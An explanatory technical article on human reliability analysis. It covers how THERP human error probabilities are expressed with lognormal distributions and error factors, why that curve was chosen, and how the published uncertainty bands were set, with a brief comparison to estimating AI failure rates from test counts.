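# Lognormal distributions and error factors for human error probabilities, and uncertainty ranges for AI failure rates

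## Human error probabilities, the lognormal distribution and the error factor

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often people err at particular tasks, mainly in industries where a mistake can contribute to a serious accident. Nuclear power has used it most. An analyst takes a task, such as reopening a valve after maintenance, identifies the ways a trained operator could get it wrong, and assigns a probability to each. This human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person or crew errs on one occasion of a defined task. Where good records exist, the HEP is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of opportunities to make it. Good records are scarce because plant incident reports describe errors but do not count the occasions when the same work went well. Most published HEPs therefore rest partly on judgment and come with a range.

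The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). According to Boring's *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012), Alan Swain presented an early version at a symposium in 1962. Swain and his colleagues spent the rest of that decade collecting performance data, mostly for nuclear weapons assembly, and by 1975 they had extended the method to reactors. They released a draft of their handbook for nuclear plants in October 1980 and the final version in 1983. For skilled actions, Boring puts typical HEPs between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Dozens of methods have followed, and many keep THERP's format of a nominal HEP with an error factor.

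### One entry in the handbook

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, consider an operator who must pick one control out of a group that differ only in their labels. They put the probability of picking the wrong one at .003 and write the entry as .003 (.001 to .01), or three errors in a thousand occasions, with a lower bound of one and an upper bound of ten. They intend the bounds as percentiles, which are values below which a stated share of a distribution lies. The entry therefore means that the HEP has about a 5% chance of being below .001 and about a 5% chance of being above .01. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the uncertainty band. The 50th percentile, with half of the distribution on either side, is the median.

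An error here is any action outside the limits the system can tolerate. The term does not imply blame, and it excludes sabotage. It covers errors of omission, where someone skips a step, and errors of commission, where someone does a step wrongly. The .003 is the probability of the initial error only. An operator who turns the wrong control may notice that the expected display has not moved and correct the mistake. The analyst models that recovery separately.

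The estimate depends heavily on conditions. It drops to .001 if the designer groups the controls by function, and to .0005 if the panel has clear lines showing how the controls relate to the plant's systems. For turning a control in the wrong direction, Swain and Guttmann give .0005 where the control moves the way people expect, .05 where it moves against a strong expectation, and .5 where it does so and the operator is also under high stress. HRA specialists call such conditions performance shaping factors (PSFs), which include stress, labelling, training and the quality of written procedures. Space to tick off each step in a procedure has a smaller effect. An operator working through a written list of more than ten valves omits any given one with probability .01 if the procedure has no such space, and .003 if it does and the operator uses it properly.

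A nominal HEP, the figure in the handbook before any adjustment, assumes a particular setting. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, describe it as a plant in normal operation, with a qualified worker who has at least six months in the job and wears no protective clothing, adequate light and noise levels, and administrative control of about average quality for the industry. The analyst has to decide how far a real plant departs from this setting.

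### How a risk assessment uses the number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the frequency of an accident from the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a leak in the cooling system, and branches on whether each safety system works, so that every path ends in a safe state or a damaged one. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pump delivers no water if it breaks down, with probability .001 on a given demand, or if somebody has left its valve shut, with probability .003. The fault tree joins these causes with an "or", so the system fails on about .004 of demands. The event tree multiplies that .004 by the yearly frequency of the leak and by the failure probabilities of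 the other systems on the same path.

THERP calculates the human part with a small tree. Bell and Swain work through the response to a small leak, in which a control-room operator has to order a colleague to do three jobs elsewhere in the plant: check one valve, check or open a group of others, and close off the pump rooms. Giving the order and doing each of the three jobs have a nominal HEP of .01 apiece. The probability that all four actions succeed is .99⁴, or .961, so the probability of failure is .039.

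The *PRA Procedures Guide*, a 1983 manual for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses the same example, adjusted for accident conditions. The colleague now works under stress and in protective clothing, so the HEP for each of the three jobs rises from .01 to .04, and the failure probability of the whole response rises to about .12. The analysts who model the plant's systems can enter either that total or the HEP of a single step in a fault tree, alongside the pump breakdowns.

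These calculations treat each HEP as a single number. Swain and Guttmann thought this was good enough for most reliability work and reserved the ranges for studies that need a full distribution. A PRA that reports the uncertainty in its accident frequency is one such study, so its analysts need to know what the range around .003 describes.

### Variation among people and ignorance of the rate

A range of .001 to .01 for a human error probability could reflect variation among operators, shifts and control rooms. The most reliable person might err once in a thousand tries and the least reliable ten times, and the plant could still know the average across all of them exactly. The range could instead reflect ignorance, if everybody errs at much the same rate but nobody knows where in the range that rate lies.

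If the distribution averages .00375, the chance of an error the next time somebody reaches for that control is .00375, whether the band represents variation between operators or ignorance of a single rate. Over many occasions the difference is large. Suppose there are 1,000 occasions and the band runs from .001 to .009. If the band represents variation and a different operator comes up each time, the differences between operators average out. The plant should see about four errors, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.5%. If the band represents ignorance, one unknown rate governs all 1,000 occasions. The expected count could be one or nine, and the chance of ten or more is about 6%.

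More records reduce ignorance about a human error probability, but they only describe its variation more accurately. Reducing the variation requires a change in the work, such as clearer labels or better training.

Swain and Guttmann's bounds cover both the variability of people and conditions and the uncertainty of their own assessment, so they made them wider than the presumed variation among staff. The NRC ranked the contributors to uncertainty, assuming a competent analyst. The lack of data from nuclear plants came first, followed by the inexactness of models of human behaviour, the difficulty of identifying the right performance shaping factors (PSFs), and variation in human performance. If that ranking is right, most of the width of a THERP band reflects a lack of knowledge rather than variation in human performance.

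The manuals are not always so clear. Bell and Swain describe the bounds as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the HEPs expected under all possible scenarios for an action, which sounds like variation. They also tell analysts who find worse conditions than the handbook presumes, such as poor labelling, to move the HEP towards its upper bound. That is sensible if the band already covers plants with good and bad labels. But an analyst who then draws the full band around the new HEP has arguably counted the labels twice, once in the estimate and once in the width.

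Bell and Swain state plainly that the bounds come from judgment and are not statistical confidence limits, so .001 and .01 were not calculated from a count of trials.

### The lognormal distribution and its error factor

Analysts need a full distribution to calculate with an uncertainty band, and in HRA they usually choose the lognormal. A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. The curve rises steeply from zero and has a long tail towards high values. Swain and Guttmann favoured it, arguing that the error rates of skilled people cluster near the low end. A lognormal quantity is as likely to be more than three times its median as it is to be less than one third of it.

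The natural logarithm of the uncertain HEP P, X = ln P, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Taking logarithms preserves the order of numbers, so the logarithm of any percentile of P is the same percentile of X. The median of X is μ, so the median of P is exp(μ).

The error factor (EF) is the 95th percentile of P divided by its median. Its relation to σ follows in three steps.

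1. On any normal curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The 95th percentile of X is therefore μ + 1.645σ.
2. The 95th percentile of P is exp(μ + 1.645σ), which equals exp(μ) × exp(1.645σ), or the median times exp(1.645σ).
3. Dividing by the median leaves EF = exp(1.645σ). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

The normal curve is symmetric, so the 5th percentile of X is μ − 1.645σ and the 5th percentile of P is the median divided by EF. The 95th percentile is then EF² times the 5th, which is why many manuals define the error factor as the square root of that ratio. In the draft handbook, Swain and Guttmann assumed that, for differences among trained staff alone, the 95th percentile was four times the 5th, and they gave the standard deviation as 0.42. A ratio of four means an EF of 2, which gives σ = ln(2)/1.645 = 0.421, in agreement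 with their figure.

The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. The median of the logarithms converts back to the median of the values, but the mean of the logarithms does not convert back to their mean. For example, .001 and .009 are equally far from .003 in ratio, but their average is .005, because high values raise the mean more than low values lower it.

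To find it exactly, multiply each value exp(x) by the height of the normal curve at x, and add up over all x. The normal curve has −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) in its exponent, and multiplying by exp(x) adds x to that. Completing the square gives

x − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = μ + σ²/2 − (x − μ − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term is the exponent of another normal curve, with the same spread and its centre moved up to μ + σ². The area under any normal curve is 1, so that part of the sum contributes a factor of 1. What remains is

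mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = median × exp(σ²/2)

*Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA guide by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives the same formulas. The table applies them to five error factors.

| Error factor | σ | 95th percentile ÷ 5th | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 1.09 | 58th |
| 3 | 0.67 | 9 | 1.25 | 63rd |
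| 5 | 0.98 | 25 | 1.61 | 69th |
| 10 | 1.40 | 100 | 2.66 | 76th |
| 30 | 2.07 | 900 | 8.48 | 85th |

The ratio of the mean to the median grows slowly at first and then very fast as the EF increases, because σ is squared inside an exponential. At an EF of 3, the mean is 25% above the median. At an EF of 30, it is about eight and a half times the median, and 85% of the distribution lies below the mean. Above an EF of about 220, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile, so it falls outside the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

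### The wrong-control error worked through

Bell and Swain take their figures from the final version of the handbook, which gives the probability of selecting the wrong control as .003 (EF = 3). The calculation below treats .003 as the median.

- 5th percentile: .003 / 3 = .001
- 95th percentile: .003 × 3 = .009
- σ: ln(3) / 1.645 = 1.099 / 1.645 = 0.668
- Mean: .003 × exp(0.668² / 2) = .003 × 1.25 = .00375

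The draft's upper bound was .01, slightly above the .009 calculated here. Under this lognormal, the chance of a value above .01 is 3.6%, rather than the 5% intended in the draft. The difference is too small to matter given the other uncertainties about the number.

A change in the width matters more. If the median stays at .003 and the EF rises to 10, the band runs from .0003 to .03 and the mean more than doubles, to .0080. The probability of error on a single occasion is the mean, so greater uncertainty raises the calculated risk even when the analyst's best estimate has not changed.

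That result depends on reading .003 as a median. Bell and Swain say that this is usually right for the handbook's figures, and the NRC calls it the usual practice, though it leaves the interpretation to the analyst. Britton and colleagues compare the median and mean readings for a component that fails 50 times per million hours, with an EF of 9. If 50 is the median, the 95th percentile is 450 and the mean is 122. If 50 is the mean, the median falls to about 20 and the 95th percentile to 184. They then compare an established design with a redundant replacement, and find that the choice of reading can decide which looks less risky.

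They advise treating the given figure as the median and widening the EF around it. This keeps the median fixed but raises the mean, which goes from 62 to 122 in their own example as the EF increases from 3 to 9, so the widening is not neutral for risk as they describe it. They criticise holding the mean at 50 while the EF increases because it makes the risk look lower, but this leaves the expected number of failures unchanged and lowers the median. An analyst who widens the EF should therefore state whether the median or the mean stayed fixed.

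Some entries in the 1980 draft do not fit the formula because their upper and lower bounds differ from the estimate by unequal factors. For failing to mate a connector properly, Swain and Guttmann give .01 (.005 to .05), a factor of 2 downwards and 5 upwards. A lognormal with its 5th and 95th percentiles at those bounds has an EF of about 3.2, the square root of 10, but its median is .016 rather than .01. No lognormal fits all three numbers, so the analyst has to drop one. The final handbook mostly avoids this problem by giving a single error factor.

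An EF of 3 turns a median of .003 into a mean of .00375 whether the task is well studied or the estimate is a guess, so this arithmetic can't show whether a width is right. Swain and Guttmann set their widths by judgment, so anyone who relies on them needs to know how they arrived at factors such as 3, 5 and 10, and whether the error rates that others later observed fell inside the bands. If too many fell outside, plant risk calculations have understated the uncertainty. Where the handbook's medians were sound, the calculations have probably understated the risk too, since the mean rises with the width.

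Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. A developer that gives a model 1,000 test tasks and counts three failures also arrives at .003. Unlike most HEPs, this figure comes from a count of trials, so a statistician can calculate a range around it from the count alone. That range accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for differences between the test tasks and what people later ask the model to do. One model may also serve a very large number of users, so any error in its estimated failure rate applies everywhere it is used, whereas differences among human operators tend to balance out over many occasions. The record of the error factors may offer some guidance on what else the range around .003 should include and how wide it should be.

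## Why a lognormal shape was chosen

The formulas that turn an error factor into a mean or a percentile hold only if the lognormal is the right curve for an uncertain HEP. Swain and Guttmann could not check this against plant records. In the NRC's 1980 draft handbook, they called the curve's parameters speculative and said the curve was only suggestive until someone collected more data on nuclear plant staff. They based their argument for the lognormal on how skilled people perform, and analysts of equipment failures were already using it. Two more arguments come from the mathematics of multiplication. Together, these arguments strongly support a skewed curve but give much weaker support for the lognormal in particular.

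### How skilled people perform

In earlier work on weapon systems, Swain and Guttmann had assumed a roughly normal curve, with the extremes of performance 50% above and below the average. They doubted that this curve would suit nuclear plants. The psychologist David Wechsler had pointed out in 1952 that few human traits follow a normal curve. Height and other bodily lengths come closest, but even these are often asymmetric.

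One argument for the lognormal shape is that skilled people in industry do work they know well. Most of them rarely make errors, so their error rates bunch near the bottom of the scale, and a few lie well above. Laboratory scores tend to spread evenly around the average, because experimenters make tasks difficult on purpose to get enough errors to analyse. A human error probability also cannot fall below zero, which leaves more room for spread upwards than downwards.

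This is a reason to expect a long upper tail, but gamma and Weibull curves can have one too, and Swain and Guttmann list both among the curves that may fit data on human performance. They also mention that managers promote people who do far better than their group, and retrain, reassign or dismiss those who do consistently worse. This should shorten the upper tail, because the workers with the highest error rates are the most likely to leave the job.

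Three pieces of evidence were cited for the lognormal shape. Swain's 1967 analysis of performance data found lognormal-type curves for simple tasks, but curves for complicated tasks were only slightly skewed and close to normal. The evidence is therefore weakest for complicated work, which includes much of what operators do in an accident. A. E. Green's 1969 study for the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority measured how long people took to respond to a simulated alarm during normal work at a nuclear plant, and found that the times were lognormal. Jens Rasmussen and his coworkers at Denmark's Risø laboratory got similar results at research reactors but did not publish them.

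Green and Rasmussen measured times, and a lognormal distribution of times does not imply a lognormal distribution of error probabilities. The two can be connected if an error means responding too late. Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, compares HRA methods that include one of this type, the HCR/ORE correlation, which gives operators' response times a lognormal distribution. If the median response time is m, the time available is T and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, then

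HEP = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Suppose the median crew needs 10 minutes and 5% of crews need more than 30. Then σ is 0.668, the same as for an EF of 3. If the accident allows 30 minutes, the HEP is .05. If it allows 60, the HEP is about .004.

The lognormal here gives a single HEP for each time limit and does not describe how uncertain that HEP is. An analyst could put a second lognormal on the median time m to reflect uncertainty about how fast crews are. The resulting distribution for the HEP would not be lognormal, because Φ never exceeds 1 and a lognormal has no upper limit. So if response times are the evidence, they support a distribution other than the lognormal for the HEP.

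### Equipment data in the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), which the NRC later described as the first major application of PRA techniques, used lognormals for equipment five years before the draft handbook appeared. The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains why its analysts wanted distributions. Records of failed pumps, valves and relays came from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and a small number of reactors, and these sources agreed only to within a factor of ten to a hundred. The results also had to apply to a population of 100 reactors, whose components would differ from plant to plant. A single best value for each failure rate would have hidden both the disagreement between sources and the variation between plants.

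The NRC's analysts plotted the published rates for each type of component, gave more weight to nuclear experience, and chose a range to cover about 90% of the points. They rounded the endpoints to the nearest half power of ten, so each begins with a 1 or a 3. They then treated the endpoints as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal, which has two parameters, so two percentiles determine exactly one curve. They refer readers to a companion appendix on fault trees for the choice of a lognormal.

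The width of the ranges is a better reason for choosing the lognormal than its number of parameters, since two percentiles also determine exactly one normal curve. A normal curve fitted to a range from .001 to .1 would have a median of about .05 and put almost 5% of its probability below zero. The lognormal has a median of .01 and stays positive. When sources disagree by a factor of a hundred, an analyst needs a curve that expresses uncertainty as ratios, and the lognormal is the most familiar one.

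The NRC also compared its lognormals with the raw data for pumps, valves, electrical clutches and diesels. It warned that the curves would not necessarily fit the data best, since its analysts had set them by weighing the sources rather than by fitting them to the data. WASH-1400 therefore gives little independent evidence that even equipment failure rates are lognormal. It did give later analysts a practical reason to use the lognormal too. Swain and Guttmann remark that one might want the same distribution for human errors as for equipment because it makes computing easier.

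### Multiplied influences and easy products

In HRA, analysts adjust an HEP by multiplying it. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann double the HEP of a task done at very low arousal. Under moderately high stress, they double it for a step-by-step task and multiply it by 5 for an interactive task, which requires continual interplay with the plant's displays. For a plant that does not tag valves taken out of their normal position, they multiply the relevant HEPs by 10. They apply the stress multipliers to the bounds as well, so .003 (.001 to .01) becomes .015 (.005 to .05) for an interactive task under stress, and the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound stays at 10.

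If many conditions each multiply an HEP by some factor, its logarithm is a sum of many terms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no single term dominates, so the HEP is approximately lognormal. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the shape, because it supports the lognormal specifically rather than skewed distributions in general.

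Multiplying many independent factors, none of them dominant, tends to produce a lognormal distribution, but these conditions are doubtful in HRA. Most estimates involve only a few adjustments, and these are unlikely to be independent, since a plant with poor labels may well have poor procedures and training too. One influence can also dominate. Swain and Guttmann judged that extremely high stress outweighs most other PSFs, so they gave such tasks their own HEPs instead of applying a multiplier. Their general guideline for work under severe stress is a fixed band from .03 to .75. Multiplied HEPs also need a cap below 1, and for untagged valves they set a maximum of .5.

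The lognormal is convenient for the product of two independent uncertain probabilities, because the medians multiply and the variances of the logarithms add. Take one error with a median of .003 and an EF of 3, and a second with a median of .01 and an EF of 5. The chance of both has a median of .00003, and

σ = √(0.668² + 0.978²) = 1.185

which corresponds to an EF of exp(1.645 × 1.185), or about 7. With a calculator, the analyst can do the same along a whole path of an event tree.

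However, the "or" in a fault tree adds probabilities, and a sum of lognormals is not lognormal. Martz, Beckman and colleagues (1983), in *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, found it difficult or impossible to derive the exact distribution for all but the simplest trees. Since WASH-1400, analysts have mostly used Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a value for each probability from its distribution, calculates the system's failure probability, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution of results.

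Monte Carlo simulation works with any distribution, so it removes most of the mathematical advantage of the lognormal. In 1983, lognormals were still faster to compute. For a fault tree with 259 basic events (the individual faults and errors at its base), Martz and colleagues needed about 156 seconds of processor time for 10,000 repetitions with lognormals and about 3,900 seconds with gamma distributions. That difference no longer matters much, but the habit of using lognormals has lasted, as in Boufenar's *Uncertainty Propagation in Probabilistic Safety Analysis Using Lognormal Distribution* (2023).

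### Whether the choice of curve matters

Swain and Guttmann argued that even if the lognormal was wrong, using it instead of a normal or another similar curve would usually make no material difference to an analysis. They cited a test that W. E. Vesely ran during the preparation of WASH-1400, using Monte Carlo simulation with different distributions for the human errors. The predicted unavailability of the safety subsystems, meaning the chance that each would not work when needed, hardly changed. They also cited Mills and Hatfield, who in 1974 timed people on several realistic tasks. Weibull curves fitted the times best, but a normal curve was nearly as good for practical purposes.

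Mills and Hatfield also measured times, so their result is weak evidence about error probabilities. Vesely's test is more relevant, but WASH-1400 needed results only to within about a factor of ten, so a twofold difference would probably not have counted as material. Swain and Guttmann suggest that the distribution's shape matters little because a well-designed system offers so many chances to recover that no single human error affects it much. This is plausible, but it would not apply to a system that depends on one operator action. They also warn that an exponential or extreme-value distribution might give different results.

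Martz and colleagues tested whether the choice of curve matters, using twelve fault trees from a risk assessment of Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, a pressurised water reactor. The human error rates came partly from Swain and Guttmann's handbook. They gave every basic event the same 5th and 95th percentiles and varied the curve between them. Four skewed curves (gamma, log-gamma, lognormal and log-uniform) led to nearly the same 5th and 95th percentiles for the whole system, so the choice among them matters little to a reader who needs only that range.

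Symmetric input distributions (normal and uniform) shifted the estimated system failure probabilities upward and made them look less uncertain. Lognormal inputs gave a generally lower median and a much higher 99th percentile than the other skewed distributions. For the high-pressure injection system, which pumps cooling water into the reactor, lognormal inputs gave a median failure probability of 0.0067, a mean of 0.0108, a 95th percentile of 0.030 and a 99th percentile of 0.073.

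A single HEP shows the same effect. All four curves in the table have a 5th percentile of .0003 and a 95th percentile of .03, as does a lognormal with a median of .003 and an EF of 10. The log-uniform curve spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the HEP between two limits.

| Curve | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | .0030 | .0080 | .078 |
| Log-uniform | .0030 | .0075 | .037 |
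| Gamma | .0060 | .0094 | .047 |
| Normal | .0152 | .0152 | .036 |

The mean differs by about a quarter among the skewed curves and doubles if the analyst uses a normal curve. The 99th percentile of the lognormal is about twice that of the log-uniform and the normal. The curves differ less with an EF of 3, where the mean is .00375 for a lognormal and .005 for a normal curve with the same band.

The comparison also depends on which two numbers the analyst holds fixed. When Martz and colleagues instead matched the median and the 95th percentile in one of their trees, the gamma curves were the ones that moved the system's results to lower values. A handbook entry that gives a median and an error factor fixes those same two percentiles. Martz and colleagues concluded that no family of curves is best for every purpose.

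### From differences between workers to the analyst's ignorance

The argument about skilled workers concerns differences between people, but most of the width of a THERP band reflects uncertainty about the HEP itself. Swain and Guttmann widened their 4:1 range for trained staff because plant work is more varied and less routine than factory work, and because they did not know any particular plant's administrative practices or relevant PSFs. They set the bounds wide enough that they felt confident the range contained the true HEP, but admitted that it was difficult to give an exact probability that it did.

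This step is partly justified. If an analyst knows how HEPs vary across a plant's operators but not who will be on shift, one curve describes both the variation and the analyst's ignorance. The NRC could have made a similar argument for its 100 reactors. It treated its ranges as variation across that population, but noted that a Bayesian could read them as prior distributions, which describe an analyst's beliefs before seeing further data. The two readings give the same curve for a plant that nothing distinguishes from the rest.

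The extra width has no such support. It covers the possibility that the handbook's estimate is wrong for everybody, and no study of operators or alarms shows what shape that uncertainty should have. The multiplication argument gives somewhat more support. If an estimate is the product of several uncertain multipliers, and the analyst's errors in them are independent, the combined error is roughly lognormal. But Swain and Guttmann set their bounds by judgment rather than factor by factor, and some mistakes, such as overlooking a way in which a crew could misread its instruments, are not errors in a multiplier.

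A more modest defence is that people who estimate rare events tend to think in ratios. An analyst who feels sure of a number "within a factor of three" is already using a logarithmic scale, and a symmetrical bell curve on that scale is a lognormal distribution. The scale seems a reasonable description of such judgments, but the symmetry is an extra assumption, which Swain and Guttmann dropped for tasks such as mating a connector.

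### Probabilities above 1

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. This hardly matters for small HEPs. With a median of .003 and an EF of 10, the chance of a value above 1 is about one in 60,000. It matters a good deal for larger HEPs. Under Swain and Guttmann's general guideline for HEPs above .01, the upper bound is 2 to 5 times the estimate. At a factor of 5, any estimate above .2 has an upper bound greater than 1.

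With a median of .3 and an EF of 5, σ is 0.978 and the 95th percentile is 1.5. On the log scale, 1 lies ln(1/.3)/0.978, or 1.23, standard deviations above the median, so about 11% of the distribution lies above 1, where no probability can be. The formula for the mean gives .48, which includes the contribution of these impossible values.

Analysts can correct for values above 1 in more than one way. Counting each of them as exactly 1 lowers the mean to .40. Truncating the distribution, which discards those values and rescales the rest, lowers the mean to .33, the median to .26 and the 95th percentile to .81. The truncated curve no longer has the median or the error factor that the analyst entered.

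Martz and colleagues truncated the distributions by having their program reject any draw above 1 and draw again, and lognormal inputs produced a substantial number of rejections. This also affected probabilities far below 1, because the program drew the same percentile for all basic events that rested on the same estimate and rejected them together. For example, if one HEP reaches 1 at its 97th percentile and is linked to another that reaches 1 only at its 99.99th, the program can never draw the second above its 97th percentile. The top 3% of the second HEP's distribution, where much of its risk may lie, is cut off.

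In the draft, Swain and Guttmann capped every upper bound at .999. For one of their tables they also wrote a separate rule for HEPs above .5. Below .5, the bounds are 0.2 and 2 times the HEP, so .3 has a band from .06 to .6. Above .5, they apply the same factors to the probability of success:

lower bound = 1 − 2(1 − HEP)

upper bound = 1 − 0.2(1 − HEP)

An HEP of .9 means a success probability of .1, which gets a band from .02 to .2, so the HEP gets a band from .8 to .98. This keeps every bound between 0 and 1 and treats success as the rare event when failure is likely. But the band changes abruptly at an HEP of .5. An HEP of .49 has a band from .098 to .98, while an HEP of .51 has one from .02 to .90, so a slightly higher estimate has lower bounds. The beta distribution, which some later methods use, runs from 0 to 1, so it doesn't require switching between failure and success probabilities.

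## How the error factors of 3, 5 and 10 were set

Swain and Guttmann explain their bounds in a chapter of the 1980 draft on the distribution of human performance. They began with measurements of how much workers differ from one another, which alone support an error factor (EF) below 2. They then widened the bounds based on their judgment of how much they did not know about plants and tasks.

### How much workers differ

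The psychologist David Wechsler measured people at tasks as different as running the 100-yard dash and assembling radio tubes. He doubted that human abilities follow a normal curve and wanted a measure of spread that was less sensitive to the curve's shape than the standard deviation. His range ratio is the highest score in a group divided by the lowest, after discarding the top and bottom 0.1% of scores. The group has to be homogeneous. For example, a group of runners should not mix trained athletes with people who have never trained. Wechsler found ratios of about 3 to 5 for abilities in general. For production work the ratio was rarely above 3 and usually nearer 2, as in these two rows from his results.

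| Task | People | Average | Highest and lowest | Range ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting filaments in electric bulbs | 100 | 104.9 an hour | 132 and 75 | 1.73 |
| Typing | 616 | 53.4 words a minute | 85 and 30 | 2.03 |

The fastest typist was 2.8 times as fast as the slowest, and the ratio fell to about 2 only when Wechsler left out the extreme scores. He also suspected that workers kept their output close to an unwritten norm, even when paid by the piece, which would have narrowed the range further.

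These figures measure output, which matters little in a nuclear plant. Wechsler himself warned that ratios based on errors alone would probably be misleading. One likely reason is that a very careful worker makes almost no errors, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous ratio.

L. W. Rook, a colleague of Swain's at Sandia National Laboratories, checked this in 1962 with six months of defect records from a large plant that made electronic and electromechanical components. He expected managers to retrain or remove the workers who did worst on whatever they cared about. In most factories that is output, but in nuclear weapons production it is defects, so he expected defect rates there to vary little between workers. Rook tabulated the differences between workers for several types of defect and found ratios of about 2:1. In 1965 he wrote that the best workers are almost never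 more than three times better than the worst.

Rook's unpublished study is the only evidence in this derivation that concerns errors, and it has two weaknesses as a guide to reactors. It compared workers at a single plant, so it could not show how much error rates differ between plants. The sorting Rook described also depends on managers seeing enough errors to tell careful workers from careless ones. They can do this on an assembly line, where people repeat a small task thousands of times, but a reactor operator may face a particular emergency only once in a career.

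### The 4:1 ratio and the standard deviation of 0.42

Swain and Guttmann assumed a 4:1 ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles of trained plant staff, a range that covers 90% of them, whereas Wechsler's ratio covers 99.8% of a group. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart on the log scale, so σ is ln(4)/3.29, or 0.42, and the EF is 2. An HEP of .003 with this EF has a band from .0015 to .006.

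Comparing 4:1 directly with 2:1 or 3:1 is misleading because the ratios span different shares of the workforce. If each ratio describes a lognormal distribution, σ is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the number of standard deviations it spans. That number is 6.18 for Wechsler's definition, which covers the middle 99.8% of a normal curve, and 3.29 for Swain and Guttmann's.

| Ratio | Share of workers it spans | σ | Error factor |
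|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1, typical in Rook's defect data | 99.8% | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 3:1, rarely exceeded in production work | 99.8% | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 5:1, the top of Wechsler's general range | 99.8% | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 4:1, assumed for nuclear plant staff | 90% | 0.42 | 2.0 |

The assumed spread is therefore much wider than the spreads Wechsler or Rook usually observed. A σ of 0.42 implies a ratio of about 13.5:1 over the middle 99.8% of workers. Swain and Guttmann do not explain why they chose 4 or discuss the change of percentiles. The extra width may still be sensible, since plant work is less uniform than factory work, but it means they had already used judgment before they began to widen the band for other reasons.

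### Widening the band for unknown plants

The published bands are much wider than 4:1, mainly because Swain and Guttmann did not know the practices of the plants that would use them. Their chapter on tagging shows how much such practices can matter. Plants hang tags on valves and switches that staff have moved out of their normal positions, as a reminder to restore them. At one plant, Swain and Guttmann found a system they considered excellent. A dedicated operator, the Tagging Controller, numbered and logged every tag, and after maintenance restored the equipment himself and removed the tags.

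In practice the system sometimes broke down. When the Tagging Controller was too busy, he removed the tags from a set of valves but left the valves as they were, and asked a supervisor to send another operator to restore them from a list. During shutdowns, when staff move many valves, the plant used no tags. One person restored each valve from a list, and nobody checked the result.

Suppose a second person checking valve positions would overlook one wrongly positioned valve in ten. A plant with such a checker has a tenth as many uncorrected errors as a plant without one. This tenfold difference is larger than the whole 4:1 range assumed for differences between workers, and an analyst working only from written procedures would not discover whether staff do the check.

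Swain and Guttmann did not calculate how much wider the bands should be, but we can work backwards to find how much they added. If differences between workers are independent of the other sources of uncertainty, the variances of the logarithms add, so subtracting the variance between workers, 0.42², from the total leaves the part due to the other sources.

| Published error factor | Error factor left after removing differences between workers |
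|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 9.0 |

Even if every operator performed identically, an error factor of 10 would fall only to 9. Wechsler's and Rook's measurements therefore barely affect the widest bands and modestly affect the narrowest.

The values 3 and 10 probably come partly from the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), whose analysts rounded the ranges for equipment failures to half powers of ten. Swain's *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1978) described the handbook as an expansion of that study's human error analyses. Half a power of ten is 3.16, so a band extending a factor of 3.16 either side of an estimate spans one power of ten. Bell and Swain round their bounds to keep this ratio of 10 when the EF is 3, so an estimate of .001 has a band from .0003 to .003. An EF of 10 covers two powers of ten. Because the factors are steps on a coarse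 scale, an EF of 3 does not mean that 4 was found to be too wide.

### The general guidelines of 1980

For tasks that the handbook does not list, the draft gives general guidelines that an analyst can use to choose the bounds from the size of the HEP or the type of task. The guidelines assume experienced staff.

| HEP or task | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| HEP below .001 | HEP ÷ 10 | HEP × 10 |
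| HEP from .001 to .01 | HEP ÷ 3 | HEP × 3 |
| HEP above .01 | HEP ÷ 5 | HEP × 2 to × 5 |
| Step-by-step procedure in routine, essentially static conditions, such as calibration, with an HEP above .001 | HEP ÷ 3 to ÷ 5 | HEP × 3 to × 5 |
| The same, with an HEP below .001 | HEP ÷ 10 | HEP × 10 |
| Step-by-step procedure in nonroutine circumstances that could shut down the turbine or reactor | HEP ÷ 5 | HEP × 10 |
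| Continual interplay between operator and displays in routine conditions, such as raising or reducing power | HEP ÷ 10 | HEP × 10 |
| Severe stress, such as a large loss of cooling water, safety systems in an unclear state, or time pressure after a first response has failed | .03 | .75 |

No lower bound may fall below .00005, or 5 in 100,000, and no upper bound may exceed .999.

The width depends on the size of the HEP because Swain and Guttmann thought people know less about rare errors. HEPs between .001 and .01 generally belong to routine, rule-based tasks, which they knew best. HEPs above .01 were uncommon and occurred under conditions that invite error, such as high stress or checking equipment with no indicator of its correct state. They advised analysts to judge those cases individually and often to leave more room above the estimate than below it.

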